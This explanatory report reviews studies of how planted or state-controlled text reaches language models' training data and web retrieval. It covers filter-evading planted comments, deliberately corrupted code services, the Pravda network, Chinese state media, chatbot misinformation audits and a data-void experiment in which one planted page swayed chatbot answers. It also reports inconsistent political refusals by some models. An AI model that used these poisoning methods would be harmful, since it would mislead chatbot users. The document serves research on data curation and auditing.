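The wording of a planted comment makes little difference to whether it passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, repeatedly rewrite the planted comments using feedback from the filters, but the rewritten comments did not survive significantly more often. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes the score of a long article. Removing duplicate documents had no effect either, presumably because two different articles with the same comment are still different pages.

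Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on planted text that had passed the filters. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, while the random characters of a gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2 per cent. In another attack, the rewriting kept most of the harmful content but preserved the trigger in only 6.7 per cent of documents. Rewriting is much better at removing backdoors than at removing slant, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve opinions expressed in fluent English, including slanted ones.

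Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that filters for computer code are similarly insensitive to content. They tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Two thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6 per cent passed a public curation process, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. They also tested pages from a crawler tarpit, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4 per cent of this output passed curation at first, but a trivial change of format raised the share to 91.9 per cent.

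#### Limits of the estimate

HALFLIFE is entirely a simulation, and Graf and colleagues posted only to test websites on their own machines. On a real site, a spam filter or moderator might delete a comment before a crawler arrives. A stored copy of the page doesn't show whether the site has either, so the 3.4 per cent figure may be too high. The researchers also used a single open filtering process. Companies with their own crawlers and filters might keep far more comments, or none if they strip out every comment section before training.

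An attacker could also get more text through by choosing which pages to comment on. The English filter removes about 60 per cent of the pages that reach it, and an attacker who comments only on English pages would avoid most of that loss. The 0.13 per cent figure is a rough estimate that assumes the attacker picks pages at random and the developer takes no special care with comments.

### Why advertisements fail

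An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of websites without asking their owners, but Graf and colleagues found that the text of these advertisements never reaches the training data. When someone opens a page, a script in the browser runs a quick auction and loads the winning advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so it stores an empty space instead. The study found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages.

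Some crawlers run scripts, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that runs them. About three quarters of the slots then held an advertisement inside a frame, a separate document whose words are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but all of it was topic suggestions from Google or stray program code.

These results cover only advertisements placed by automated networks. Sponsored articles and paid press releases are ordinary text on the page, so a crawler copies them with the rest.

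### Planted pages in real crawls

Two studies have tracked text that other people planted. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses where Reddit users said they were running tarpits or poisoning services. It also found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made by filtering Common Crawl and removing duplicates. A single page of nonsense won't harm a model, but its presence shows that deliberately planted text can get through crawling, filtering and deduplication into a published training set.

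The other study is DFRLab's April 2026 audit of Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's sitemap, a file that lists its pages for crawlers, and suggests that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rate the site as more valuable. The site was still adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them.

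*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive's size at over 300 billion pages, so the 40,000 pages from the English Pravda site are about one in every 7.5 million. If those pages are of average length, their share of the text is about 1/75 of the smallest share Graf and colleagues tested in their brand experiments.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports far larger numbers. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the network and found nearly 2 million documents for 2024 alone, excluding English. This count almost certainly includes ordinary journalism. It starts in 2013, long before the "pravda" sites for Western readers existed, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68 per cent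 of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

The same doubt applies to Brandizzi's check of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Its high-quality part contained 30 documents per million from the listed domains, compared with 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi reads this as a sign that subtle propaganda is hard for filters to detect. But if many of the documents come from real newspapers, the filters may have rated them highly because they were competently written.

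### What Llama could and could not reproduce

DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached Llama 3.1, using the same completion test as for the paid press releases. One test used a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, which DFRLab thinks explains the result. Llama may also have learned the text from other sites that copied it.

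During 2023 Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get Meta's Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered the site out. Models are much more likely to recite text they have seen many times, so Llama may also have trained on the pages without memorising them. The test can confirm that a model learned a passage, but it can't show that the model didn't.

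Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its sites load their articles with a script, as many sites do with advertisements, so every page that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl was empty. The press releases on Glassbridge sites don't depend on a script, and those were what Llama had learned.

So a site's design can matter more than its budget. The people who built the Glassbridge sites probably chose a modern template without thinking about crawlers. That mistake would not be hard to fix, so the empty pages are little reassurance about later campaigns.

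### Whether the archived pages will skew models

DFRLab concludes that this much Russian propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit doesn't support that much confidence. Most Pravda articles are newer than Llama's training data, so DFRLab could not test whether the model had learned from them, as it acknowledges. It also acknowledges that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a particular model's training data, and its result for Reliable Russian News suggests how uncertain that step is.

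Some developers deliberately exclude the Pravda network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the making of a multilingual model, reports that the model's developers excluded websites under EU sanctions and counted the network among them. Other developers may remove many of the network's copied articles when they filter out duplicates.

Planted text could reach the training data without changing a model's answers. Llama can reproduce the RT article, but DFRLab did not test how the chat version answers when asked whether the laboratories exist. A model that has learned a false story may also have learned that it is false, especially if fact-checkers have written about it. For the war in Ukraine as a whole, a very large amount of other English text would dilute the effect of 40,000 pages.

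DFRLab's prediction is more plausible for narrow subjects, where planted pages have little competition. DFRLab makes this point about the laboratories, which received little reporting from outside Russia, and expects a greater effect in languages with less text online. But the audit does not count the competing pages on any subject, and nobody can estimate the size of the effect without that count.

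Counting pages by domain can also understate the problem. *SWARM* (2026) labels 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether each page supports a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that did, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. If a newspaper repeats a story from the Pravda network, neither a search for the network's addresses nor a filter that blocks them will catch the newspaper's version.

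The archived pages could plausibly affect some models on some subjects that few other sources cover. A researcher would need at least an open model with more recent training data to establish more than that.

### When genuine reporting leaves the crawl

Planted text can gain influence even if nobody adds more of it. If 100 planted pages and 400 genuine ones discuss a subject, the planted share is 20 per cent. If the publishers of half the genuine pages then block crawlers from copying them, the share rises to 33 per cent.

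Reliable news outlets are more likely than unreliable ones to block AI training crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the instructions that 3,668 news outlets give to crawlers. Of the outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual, 55.4 per cent blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 per cent of those with a low rating for accuracy. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent.

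The effect on commercial models may be smaller. Some newspapers that block other crawlers, such as the Washington Post and Le Monde, give OpenAI access under licensing agreements, so OpenAI can train on reporting that Common Crawl lacks. Developers that depend on public archives don't have this access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found no general decline in FineWeb, where the share of text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly.

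Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for news outlets that governments fund or control. These outlets' share of all English pages fell from 0.36 per cent in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025, but the proportion of their pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 per cent.

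Multiplying the second pair of figures by the first shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14 to only 0.18 per cent of all English pages. The second pair changed most sharply after mid-2024, when independent public broadcasters largely disappeared from the crawls because they had opted out. Part of the rise in that pair also depends on the classification used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and it counts the parent agency of Voice of America as controlled, which earlier editions did not. With the 2022 classification, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

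Languages with little text online are far more exposed. State media supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual dataset and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, more than half of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. Most of these articles were probably written for human readers, not to influence AI, but models trained on them still learn from them.

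## State-controlled media as a test case

For years, the Chinese government has published huge amounts of one-sided text on the Chinese-language web to influence its own citizens. No researcher could publish that much text to test its effect on chatbots. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the government's text to examine whether a government that controls its press also changes what foreign companies' models say. The paper, published in Nature in May 2026, reports six studies. No single one could settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the researchers audited, don't disclose their full training data.

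### State text in the training data

The first study looked for state text in CulturaX, an open dataset drawn from web crawls, with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the researchers compared the dataset with 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

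*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, explains the method. A program split every document into five-word sequences and scored its overlap with each state article from 0 to 1, counting 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents of equal length with no repeated sequences would reach that score by sharing a fifth of their sequences. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and peaked at 24 per cent for those that mentioned plenums, the meetings of the party's central committee.

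Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. However, a match shows just shared wording, so a page that quotes an official statement to criticise it could also match.

The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio may overstate state media's influence on a finished model, because developers can add a separate copy of Wikipedia to the crawled text.

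The second study tested whether commercial models had learned such text. Waight and colleagues took 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each. They counted a phrase as completed if changing fewer than about 40 per cent of the characters in the model's completion would turn it into the original. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general text.

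*Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Part of that rise may come from a change in method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, but they reused the older models' original answers, collected without that instruction.

### Further training on state news

A model can learn a phrase without changing its opinions, so the third study tested the effect of state text directly. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the researchers chose Meta's Llama 2 13B because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese web text from CulturaX.

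The researchers then asked the retrained model and the original the same questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and a judge picked the more favourable answer in each pair. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80 per cent of the time when the questions were in Chinese, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. After training on 64,000, it described China as a democratic country, while the original had described it as autocratic.

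As in the brand experiments, the percentage counts slight and strong shifts alike. State news was also far more concentrated than in ordinary pretraining. It made up all of the documents in this extra training, whereas only 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched it. The state news also came last, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own account of their work, advises caution because recently added documents tend to influence a model more. The experiment shows the direction in which state news shifts a model's output, but not how large the shift would be if the news were mixed with other training data.

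All three kinds of text made answers more favourable to the government. Scripted news had the largest effect, other state news a smaller one, and general Chinese text the smallest. The effect of the general text could be due partly to the state text within CulturaX and partly to what ordinary people write.

The effect also appeared in other languages. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that it was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, because the model breaks their text into many of the same tokens.

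### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, Waight and colleagues wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a given person is a good leader, and filled in the names of leaders, countries and institutions to make 828 questions. They asked the models each question in both languages.

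*State Media Influences LLM Responses*, by Waight and colleagues, reports a test in which nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. GPT-3.5 was therefore not simply more positive about every government when it answered in Chinese.

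For a wider set of models, GPT-4o judged the answers from OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus judged those from Anthropic models, so each also judged its own answers. The judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 822 political queries that people had sent to ChatGPT in Chinese. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's government nearly 75 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68 per cent for GPT-4o. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the researchers' templates.

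None of this shows which answer is more accurate. English-language text has its own biases, and unfairly harsh English answers could explain some of the gap.

#### The repetition on newer models

The models in the Nature paper were already obsolete when it appeared, so for *Model Audit* the researchers asked the 828 questions of nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This time a panel of six models judged the answers. All nine models were more favourable about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

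The researchers left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. That removed nearly a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results for those two models are less complete.

Measuring bias by the gap between languages can also understate it when a model is biased in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared different models' answers in the same language and combined all the comparisons into one ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out as the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer.

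### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study extended the comparison beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. In such a country, one government's rules can affect most of what people write in the language. The researchers used 6,051 questions and compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

Models favoured a government more in its own country's language when the press there was less free. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the local language was the more favourable one 75 per cent of the time for countries where the index rates press conditions as "very serious", compared with 54 per cent where it rates them as "good". *Cross-National Audit* reports the same pattern for newer models.

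Waight and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways that could affect a model's answers. For example, some of their languages have little text online for a model to learn from, so its answers in those languages might be vaguer, and a judge could read vaguer answers as less critical.

### How much of each language comes from state media

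Li and colleagues released the state media articles they found in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart as a dataset called WorldStateMedia, with 118 million articles from 136 countries. The table shows how widely exposure to state media varies by language in the multilingual part, and how much of that media comes from outlets under government editorial control.

| Language | Pages in the dataset | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
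|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media can make up a large share of the pages in a language because there are few other pages. In Uyghur, their share amounts to only about 30,000 pages, whereas the same share of the Chinese pages would be about 113 million. A government that wanted to influence models in a language with so few pages would need to publish very little.

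A high share of state media pages doesn't by itself show a slant. Norwegian Nynorsk has almost as high a share as Belarusian, but all of its state media pages come from editorially independent outlets. The remaining Uyghur state media pages come from outlets that the database used in the study had not classified.

Li and colleagues found a Chinese share of 0.2 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent in the text-matching study. Their figure is lower perhaps mainly because they counted by web address and so missed copies on other sites. The two studies also used different datasets and definitions of state media.

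Li and colleagues tested what happens when models retrieve these articles, but did not train models on them. They asked four models 720 questions about which country owns a disputed territory. When the models drew on state media, their English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 tests and more often in 2. Answers differed most between languages when a model was questioned in a country's language and read only English-language articles from that country's state media. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but didn't make them agree with Wikipedia more.

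*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) attributes a gap between chatbots' Mandarin and English answers to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language. A live chatbot can therefore show a language gap that does not come from training.

### Other explanations for the language gap

#### Developers' choices

Chinese law requires AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity, so a Chinese model's answers may reflect its developer's compliance more than its training text. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese-made models refused political requests about China much more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or fictional place. The models also refused requests to help organise peaceful pro-government rallies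 more often than requests merely to express an opinion. This resembles the priorities of China's censors, who are more concerned about people gathering than about criticism.

Models can also favour a state's position when they answer rather than refuse. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that models framed their answers in line with the Chinese state 15.98 per cent of the time in Chinese and 5.85 per cent in English, although they refused slightly less often in Chinese.

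Developers' safety training might explain the gap in American models, which Chinese regulation cannot easily explain. Osmonbekov describes a test in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to produce political criticism. The models refused 34 per cent of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Waight and colleagues removed outright refusals from their repetition, so refusals cannot account for the language gap there, though a cautious model could still soften its answers without refusing.

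*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. The study compared seven base models with the post-trained versions from the same developers. Each model read short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral about China. Post-training made all three Western models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models more favourable.

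The change was largest in Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its base model was trained mainly on Chinese text but showed no clear preference for or against China. After post-training, it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. This is evidence against the simple theory that a model trained on Chinese text will favour China.

However, the test covered clashes between countries, not the quality of China's leaders and institutions, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that don't show up in its answer to a multiple-choice question. They also found no clear evidence that post-training widens the gap between Chinese and English. All seven base models were more favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese, which fits Waight and colleagues' account. Two of those results are doubtful, and in the other five models the odds of siding with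 China rose by only about 6 to 38 per cent. Still, post-training is unlikely to have caused the shift, because base models have not yet been through it.

Even that shift may have another cause. Bladon and Bent had a language model translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and that style may have prompted the models to respond as state media would.

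Both findings could be correct. Post-training may largely determine how favourable a model is to China overall, while the text it learned from makes its answers vary with the language of the question.

#### What ordinary people write

People in China might write favourably about their government out of pride, conviction or fear, without copying state media. National pride is a weak explanation, because it would also produce a gap in free countries, where the gap is small or absent in the 37-country comparison. Conviction and fear are harder to rule out, because both could be stronger where the government controls the press, and fear of punishment is itself a result of state control.

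The Llama experiment helps separate the effect of state text from that of ordinary writing, since scripted news moved the model further than general Chinese text did. But it doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap in a commercial model. A better test would be to train two models from scratch on the same Chinese web text, with the 3.1 million matching documents removed for one of them. If the gap between Chinese and English answers were smaller in that model, state text would be responsible for at least the difference.

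### Controlling a media system and targeting a model

China's propaganda officials intended to slant the text, but probably not to influence AI models. The newest crawl in CulturaX dates from about January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the text must have been online before chatbots became an obvious target. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", and they call it institutional influence.

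State-controlled media falls between accidental bias and data poisoning. A biased hiring record usually results from many uncoordinated decisions, whereas a government department wrote the scripted news and newspapers printed it. A poisoner also coordinates the text, but does so to change a model.

A government that controls its media can also remove competing text, which an ordinary poisoner cannot do. Suppose 100 pages praise a policy and 100 criticise it. If censors delete 80 of the critical pages, praise makes up 83 per cent of what remains. An outsider who cannot delete anything would have to publish 400 more pages of praise to reach the same share. The Pravda network can add text about the war in Ukraine, but it cannot remove what newspapers in Paris or Warsaw publish. China's influence on Chinese-language answers is therefore a poor guide to what a foreign campaign could achieve with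 the same number of pages.

The findings also give governments a reason to target models. Good Authority's article reports no evidence that any government has deliberately tried to influence models through its state media, but the researchers expect governments to try if they are not doing so already. State media are well suited to this because they rarely charge readers, so crawlers can copy their articles freely.

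Chatbots may also make the message more persuasive. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Newspaper readers can take the paper's owner into account, but chatbot users usually can't see which texts shaped an answer.

As with skewed loan records, readers could not tell from the articles alone whether a government had begun to write for AI models. Proof would require something like an instruction to editors or a contract like the one Clock Tower X signed.

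A developer who wants balanced answers faces much the same problem whatever the government intended. *TildeOpen LLM* filters Russian-language text on some topics because Russian law suppresses opposing views, which leaves the state's position overrepresented online. In Chinese-language data, blocking known government and news sites would remove only about an eighth of the documents that match state media. Removing every match would remove up to a quarter of the pages on some political subjects, including any that quote the official line to dispute it.

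## Audits of chatbots in use

Auditors ask finished chatbots about known falsehoods and count how often the answers repeat them. They need no access to a model's parameters or training data, so anyone with a web browser can run such a test. In published audits, the share of answers that repeated a falsehood ranges from 5 per cent to about a third.

### How an audit works

An auditor starts with false claims that fact-checkers have already investigated and turns each into one or more questions. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites. They chose 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026. For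 each claim they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?". NewsGuard then put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

Auditors then classify, or code, the answers. NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the claim, whether any part of it accurately analysed the claim or its sources, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did all three as a debunk and one that did none as a complete failure. It called anything in between "muddled" and counted that as a failure too.

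The coding rules matter when an answer repeats a false claim but also includes a warning. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video in the magazine's name. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. An auditor who counted any warning as a debunk would have passed this answer.

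Some auditors also record which websites an answer cites. They have to count these citations separately, because a chatbot can cite a propaganda site while refuting it.

### Why an answer does not show where a falsehood came from

When a chatbot blames Ukraine for shelling the monastery, the claim may come from its training data, from text it retrieved, or from the premise of a leading question. The answer could be the same in all three cases.

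A chatbot's citations only partly show where its claims came from. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, cautions that visible citations do not reveal the whole retrieval process, and a chatbot can use a page without citing it. NPR describes research from Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. An unsupported claim might come from training or an uncited page, or it might have no source. A citation does not rule out training as the source either, because a model that has already learned a story may look up a page that agrees with it.

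A story newer than the model's knowledge cutoff cannot have come from training. To test whether the model learned an older story in training, auditors have to switch off web search, which makes the test less like ordinary use.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

The best-known audit of the Pravda network's influence, published by NewsGuard in March 2025, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The chatbots debunked the story in 48.2 per cent of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent.

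Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", though they also mentioned web crawlers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the same audit as evidence about training, but the audit can't show that the models had learned the stories in training. Some of the stories were old enough for that to be possible, but Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI* reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, which suggests that at least those answers used retrieval.

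Researchers in Britain and Switzerland soon got a much lower figure, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

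#### Explaining the gap

The choice of claims explains little of the difference. Three of the 13 questions were about claims the press had widely debunked, such as the claim that American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. The other ten were narrow, and five came from NewsGuard's report. Even if all 21 supportive answers had come from the ten narrow questions, the rate for those questions would have been only 6.6 per cent.

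The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain its answer and list its sources. Asking for sources may itself encourage a chatbot to check. NewsGuard's prompts were harder. flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Haversack of RAG* says NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in them. The same post says NewsGuard used "innocent, leading and malign" styles of prompt in another audit. The malign style tests whether a propagandist can use the chatbot, not whether the chatbot misleads someone who wants to know the truth.

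NewsGuard also included smaller services, such as Inflection's Pi and Mistral's Le Chat, which the academic researchers left out. In a later NewsGuard audit, Mistral's chatbot repeated 37 per cent of false claims, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), while The Decoder reports 10 per cent for Claude.

Timing may have lowered the second figure as well. By late April, NewsGuard's report and news coverage of it had been online for weeks, so a chatbot searching for one of the five borrowed claims could find a rebuttal. Companies also correct answers that auditors publicise. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its Bing search engine had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

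Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of conflating answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked answers, so it can't have done this throughout. But it didn't publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules, so outsiders can't check how it classified a mixed answer like Meta AI's. Keeping prompts secret does prevent developers from correcting only the answers to the test questions. The academic researchers published all their questions and data.

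The 8 per cent figure could also easily have been half or twice as large with a different set of 13 questions. All 34 links to Pravda sites came from five combinations of chatbot and question, and Copilot supplied 28 of them. For three of the questions, Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times. Neither audit therefore gives a general rate at which chatbots repeat Russian propaganda.

### Data voids

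Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable information online that poor sources dominate. The claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia is unfounded, and no established newspaper has reported on it. A chatbot that searches for it therefore finds mainly the sites that made the claim.

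The pattern of links supports this. None of the 96 answers to the three widely reported questions linked to Pravda, while 20 of the 160 answers to five questions modelled on obscure Pravda stories did. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all types of question.

That reasoning is weaker than the data, because the brand experiments suggested that planted text also has the most influence in training when little genuine text competes with it. Successful grooming might therefore appear mainly on obscure questions, as the data-void explanation also predicts.

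Data voids also don't explain most of the false answers. Of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, 17 did so without using a Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. It may have relied on other sites or on its training, or it may have invented the answers. Its answers to the same question were also unusually inconsistent, which fits invention better than a firmly learned claim. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, because different chatbots made the same mistakes, but they say they cannot rule it out.

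#### Creating a void on purpose

A propagandist can exploit a void or create one by inventing an event that no one else has written about. Reputable outlets may take days to publish a denial, if they notice at all. The Russian influence operation Storm-1516 uses invented stories of this kind. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 NewsGuard tested one of them, a claim that the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Lawfare describes supporting websites that pose as local newspapers, with names such as the "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post". In NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, ten chatbots repeated the operation's stories 31.75 per cent of the time.

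Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids even if it targets none of them.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deliberately planting false information online. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one AI-written web page of 700 to 1,000 words for each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

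The planted page influenced 31 per cent of the answers or appeared among their sources. The result depended greatly on where the researchers had published the page, as the table shows.

| Chatbot | Website over six years old | New website, submitted to Google | New website, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

Because the claims were newly invented, the chatbots can only have found them by searching. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about retrieval than an audit of old propaganda stories. It also shows that a single page can be enough to influence a chatbot's answers, but only if a search engine has indexed it.

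Of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted material (31 per cent of the total), 40 expressed some doubt, so about 22 per cent of all answers passed on the material without any warning. Sceptical questions barely reduced the chance that the page would appear, but when an answer drew on it, sceptical users got a warning 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for neutral users.

Claims attached to recent news worked best, and conspiracy theories worst. Guerra and colleagues suggest that chatbots may answer conspiratorial-sounding questions more cautiously, though they did not test this. They also assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the invented subject, which a real propagandist would have to do, perhaps through a forum or social media post.

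### Later audits

NewsGuard's results have varied widely, so a single figure means little. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between the two audits, developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes make chatbots more useful but also give them more chances to repeat falsehoods.

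But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of only 20 per cent for July, compared with 35 per cent in August. The share of answers that either repeated a claim or failed to respond fell from 40 per cent in June to 25 per cent in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that quickly. NewsGuard tests ten topical claims at a time, and the result can shift by many points if those claims happen to be obscure or well debunked.

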